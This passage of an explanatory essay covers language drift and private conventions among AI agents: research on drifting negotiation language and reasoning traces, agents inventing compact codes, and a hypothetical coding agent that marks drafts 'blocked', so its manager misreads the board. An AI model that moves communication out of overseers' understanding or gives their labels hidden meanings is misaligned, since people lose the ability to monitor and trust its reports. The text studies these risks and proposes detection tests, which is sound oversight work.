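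Developers can also make compatible models incompatible by specialising them. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle, where drivers move right, and another on Indian rules, where they move left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers chose conflicting rules on purpose, so the experiment shows how much damage a mismatch can do but not how often one occurs. The models might have avoided most of these failures by stating which country's rules they followed.

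### How agents drift away from ordinary language

Joint training can change a language that agents already share. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. Each side had private values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations and then practised to increase their scores. When both partners kept learning during practice, their messages diverged from human language. The score did not reward the use of English, so an odd phrase was as good as a normal one if the partner responded well to it.

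Lewis and colleagues therefore kept one partner as a fixed imitation of people, and added an imitation step after every four practice steps. The resulting agent could still converse with people. Its average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10 against the fixed partner, but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. Practicing with a fixed partner can keep an agent's language familiar without preparing it for the different ways people negotiate.

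Later remedies also tie agents to human language. Lockhart and colleagues describe three: alternating self-play with imitation of people, having one student learn from successive generations of teachers, and training a speaker with a fixed listener. They compare the last to their own use of an imitation of WBridge5 as a practice partner. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises research by Lee, Cho and Kiela, in which agents that began with human language drifted from it when they trained for a task score, unless the researchers constrained both grammar and meaning. Constraining grammar alone is not enough, because an agent can write grammatical English and still use a word in a way its readers do not expect.

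Drift can also affect the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, which people read to check what an agent is doing. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models on school maths problems in two ways. One had the models imitate written solutions, and the other rewarded them for a correct final answer, however they worded their reasoning. The researchers then showed parts of this reasoning to other models, without the question, and asked them to guess the final answer.

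For two of the three models, readers guessed less well after the reward-based training. Copies from separate reward-based runs also had more trouble following each other than copies trained by imitation did. The third model showed no such drift. It already produced the right answer to about 61% of the problems before training, and much of what it had to learn was to stop writing after giving it.

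Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest expected reward a model can reach. The proof doesn't establish how much reward a model loses in practice by keeping its reasoning readable, because their measure of drift also rises when a model merely becomes more confident in the right answer. They did not test this result experimentally, and their other experiments used one dataset and models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

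Agents can also develop a code without further training. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents a fictional emergency. One agent saw an alien patient's symptoms, and the other had the list of treatments, which changed every round. Each character in a message used up one second. Some pairs had 2,000 seconds per round and others only 150. Some could also discuss their results between rounds without using up any time.

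Pairs with plenty of time kept writing English, while pairs with little time and a chance to discuss often developed short codes. The researchers measured the messages' *perplexity*, which is how improbable a text is under a model of English. It averaged 1,700 for pairs that had little time but could discuss, and 320 for pairs that had plenty of time and no discussions. The researchers describe the codes as incomprehensible to people. High perplexity alone doesn't prove this, because ordinary abbreviations raise it too. But the experiment suggests that a developer who rewards agents for brief messages may get a private code without intending to.

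### When a private code may be acceptable

Some private codes may be worth having. If two copies of a model are doing a low-stakes job together, a person may care only about the result. Computers already exchange huge amounts of data in formats that people never read, although engineers documented those formats. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that human language is a poor medium for agents, partly because meanings shift during a long conversation. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys methods that let language models exchange their internal representations directly.

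This position depends on somebody being able to translate the code when necessary, and translation may fail. In the steering task, researchers tried to match the codes from different training runs, but at least 77% of the gap between self-play and cross-play remained. Translating a code into English might be easier or harder than translating between two codes.

A developer could test an English translation of coded messages by giving it to an agent that has never seen the code. If this agent does the receiver's job as well as the receiver does with the original messages, the translation has kept the information the job requires. It may still omit anything that doesn't affect the job, such as a warning that an inspector is watching.

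A private code is harder to justify if one of the agents is meant to check the other, or if people have to act on the messages. A reasonable rule would let copies use a compact code between themselves but require ordinary, defined terms in any message that others rely on. Developers should also keep a record of how the code arose. The pairs in *GlossoGen* defined their codes in the discussions between rounds, so a record of those discussions would help people begin to translate the codes.

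### A task board with four labels

Suppose a coding agent, a testing agent and their manager, Maya, share a task board with the labels "to do", "in progress", "blocked" and "done". Under the written rules, "blocked" means a task cannot continue until Maya or someone else outside the pair acts. The two agents trained together, with rewards based on how many tasks they finished.

The board has no label for "ready to test". During training, the coder sometimes marked a finished draft "blocked", and the tester learned to open such tasks at once. They kept doing this because it took one less message. The tester can tell a finished draft from a real obstacle because it sees whether the coder has just saved new code, but the board does not show Maya this information.

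In one week, the coder marks 40 tasks "blocked". Ten need something from Maya, and 30 are drafts for the tester. Maya interprets the labels by the written rules, so she misunderstands three-quarters of them. If she spends ten minutes on each draft looking for an obstacle that doesn't exist, she loses five hours. She may also tell a customer that the work is late. After a few weeks, she may start to ignore the label and overlook a task that does need her.

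The agents' results would not reveal the problem, because the second meaning helps them finish more tasks. A search for strange language would not find it either, since "blocked" is an ordinary word.

Even a test of whether the two agents agree on the word could miss that Maya uses it differently. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes having two agents judge whether a term applies to each of a sample of cases. The term passes if they contradict each other rarely enough, with a margin for chance. The coder and the tester would agree on every case, so "blocked" would pass. To catch the difference, Maya needs to be one of the two judges. If she and the coder each judge the same 60 tasks, and 20 of them are drafts waiting for the tester, they will contradict each other on those 20 and the word will fail.

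The second meaning would also become visible if whoever marks a task "blocked" had to name the person or thing it is waiting for. The coder would then have to name the tester on 30 of the 40 tasks. Maya should also add a fifth label, "ready to test". If she only banned the second meaning, the agents would still benefit from a quick signal and might give another label a double meaning. The developer could prevent the problem earlier by training the coder with a fixed tester that leaves blocked tasks alone, so that the coder would gain nothing by marking drafts "blocked".

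### Tests for private conventions

Maya could check "blocked" because we already knew it was the problem. In practice, she would need tests that can find a private convention when she doesn't know which word to suspect.

One test is cross-play between several separately trained pairs. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses a table of the scores from every pairing to identify which agents have compatible conventions. Five coders and five testers can form 25 pairs, 20 of which have not trained together. If those 20 finish far fewer tasks than the original pairs, perhaps because the new testers leave the drafts alone, the agents probably rely on private conventions. The main drawback is having to train five pairs instead of one, which may be too expensive with large models.

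Cross-play cannot detect a habit that all the pairs share. Because there is no "ready to test" label, all five pairs might use "blocked" for drafts. They would then work together perfectly but still confuse Maya.

A trial with human newcomers could reveal a shared habit like this. People who have never worked with the agents would receive the written rules, take Maya's place for a day, and say what they think each label means. The trial takes up people's time, and each person can serve as a newcomer only once. A short trial may also include few rare situations.

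Newcomers may also pick up the private meaning during the trial, which would hide the fact that the written rules are wrong. AI newcomers can do this easily. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one member of a pair with a new agent that had seen the pair's earlier messages and actions, but not the discussions in which they had defined their code. Even weaker models that had failed to invent codes themselves learned the code from use alone. Newcomers were more likely to ask about terms they could not work out from the parts, and they asked fewer questions when they had seen more history. The first hour of a trial may therefore reveal more than the last, and an AI newcomer's success is poor evidence that a person would understand.

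A more direct test, adapted from the one for a bridge program's explanations, is whether an outsider who knows only the stated convention can predict what the agents will do. An outsider who knew only Maya's rules would expect the tester to leave every "blocked" task alone, but the tester opens about 75 in every 100. A second outsider who had also studied records of the agents' past work would predict much better, which suggests that the rules leave something out.

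This test requires detailed records and a lot of reading, although a separate model could do much of the reading. The test can easily miss rare meanings. If the agents use a word in a private sense once in every 200 uses, a random sample of 100 uses has a 61% chance of containing no example. The second outsider may also do better for harmless reasons, such as having noticed that the tester usually handles short tasks first.

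Once a test has found a doubtful word, the method Schoenegger and colleagues propose can measure how far two partners disagree about it. With a 5% limit on contradictions and 95% confidence, a word needs at least 52 cases to pass even if it never causes a contradiction, so checking a large vocabulary would take a lot of work. In a trial with two small language models trained to moderate content differently, only two of six terms passed. Using only those two reduced disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%, but the researchers measured this on just 50 new cases.

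Such a test also goes out of date. In a simulation, changing how one agent used its terms after the test raised disagreement on the approved terms from 2.2% to 4.6%. Disagreement returned to about 2% once a new test had removed the affected term. A company would therefore have to repeat the test whenever it updated an agent.

Testing single words can also miss disagreements about phrases. Two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree about "high-risk". An agent may also apply the written definition when tested on a word but use the word differently at work, so Maya should compare the coder's answers about "blocked" with the labels it used in an ordinary week.
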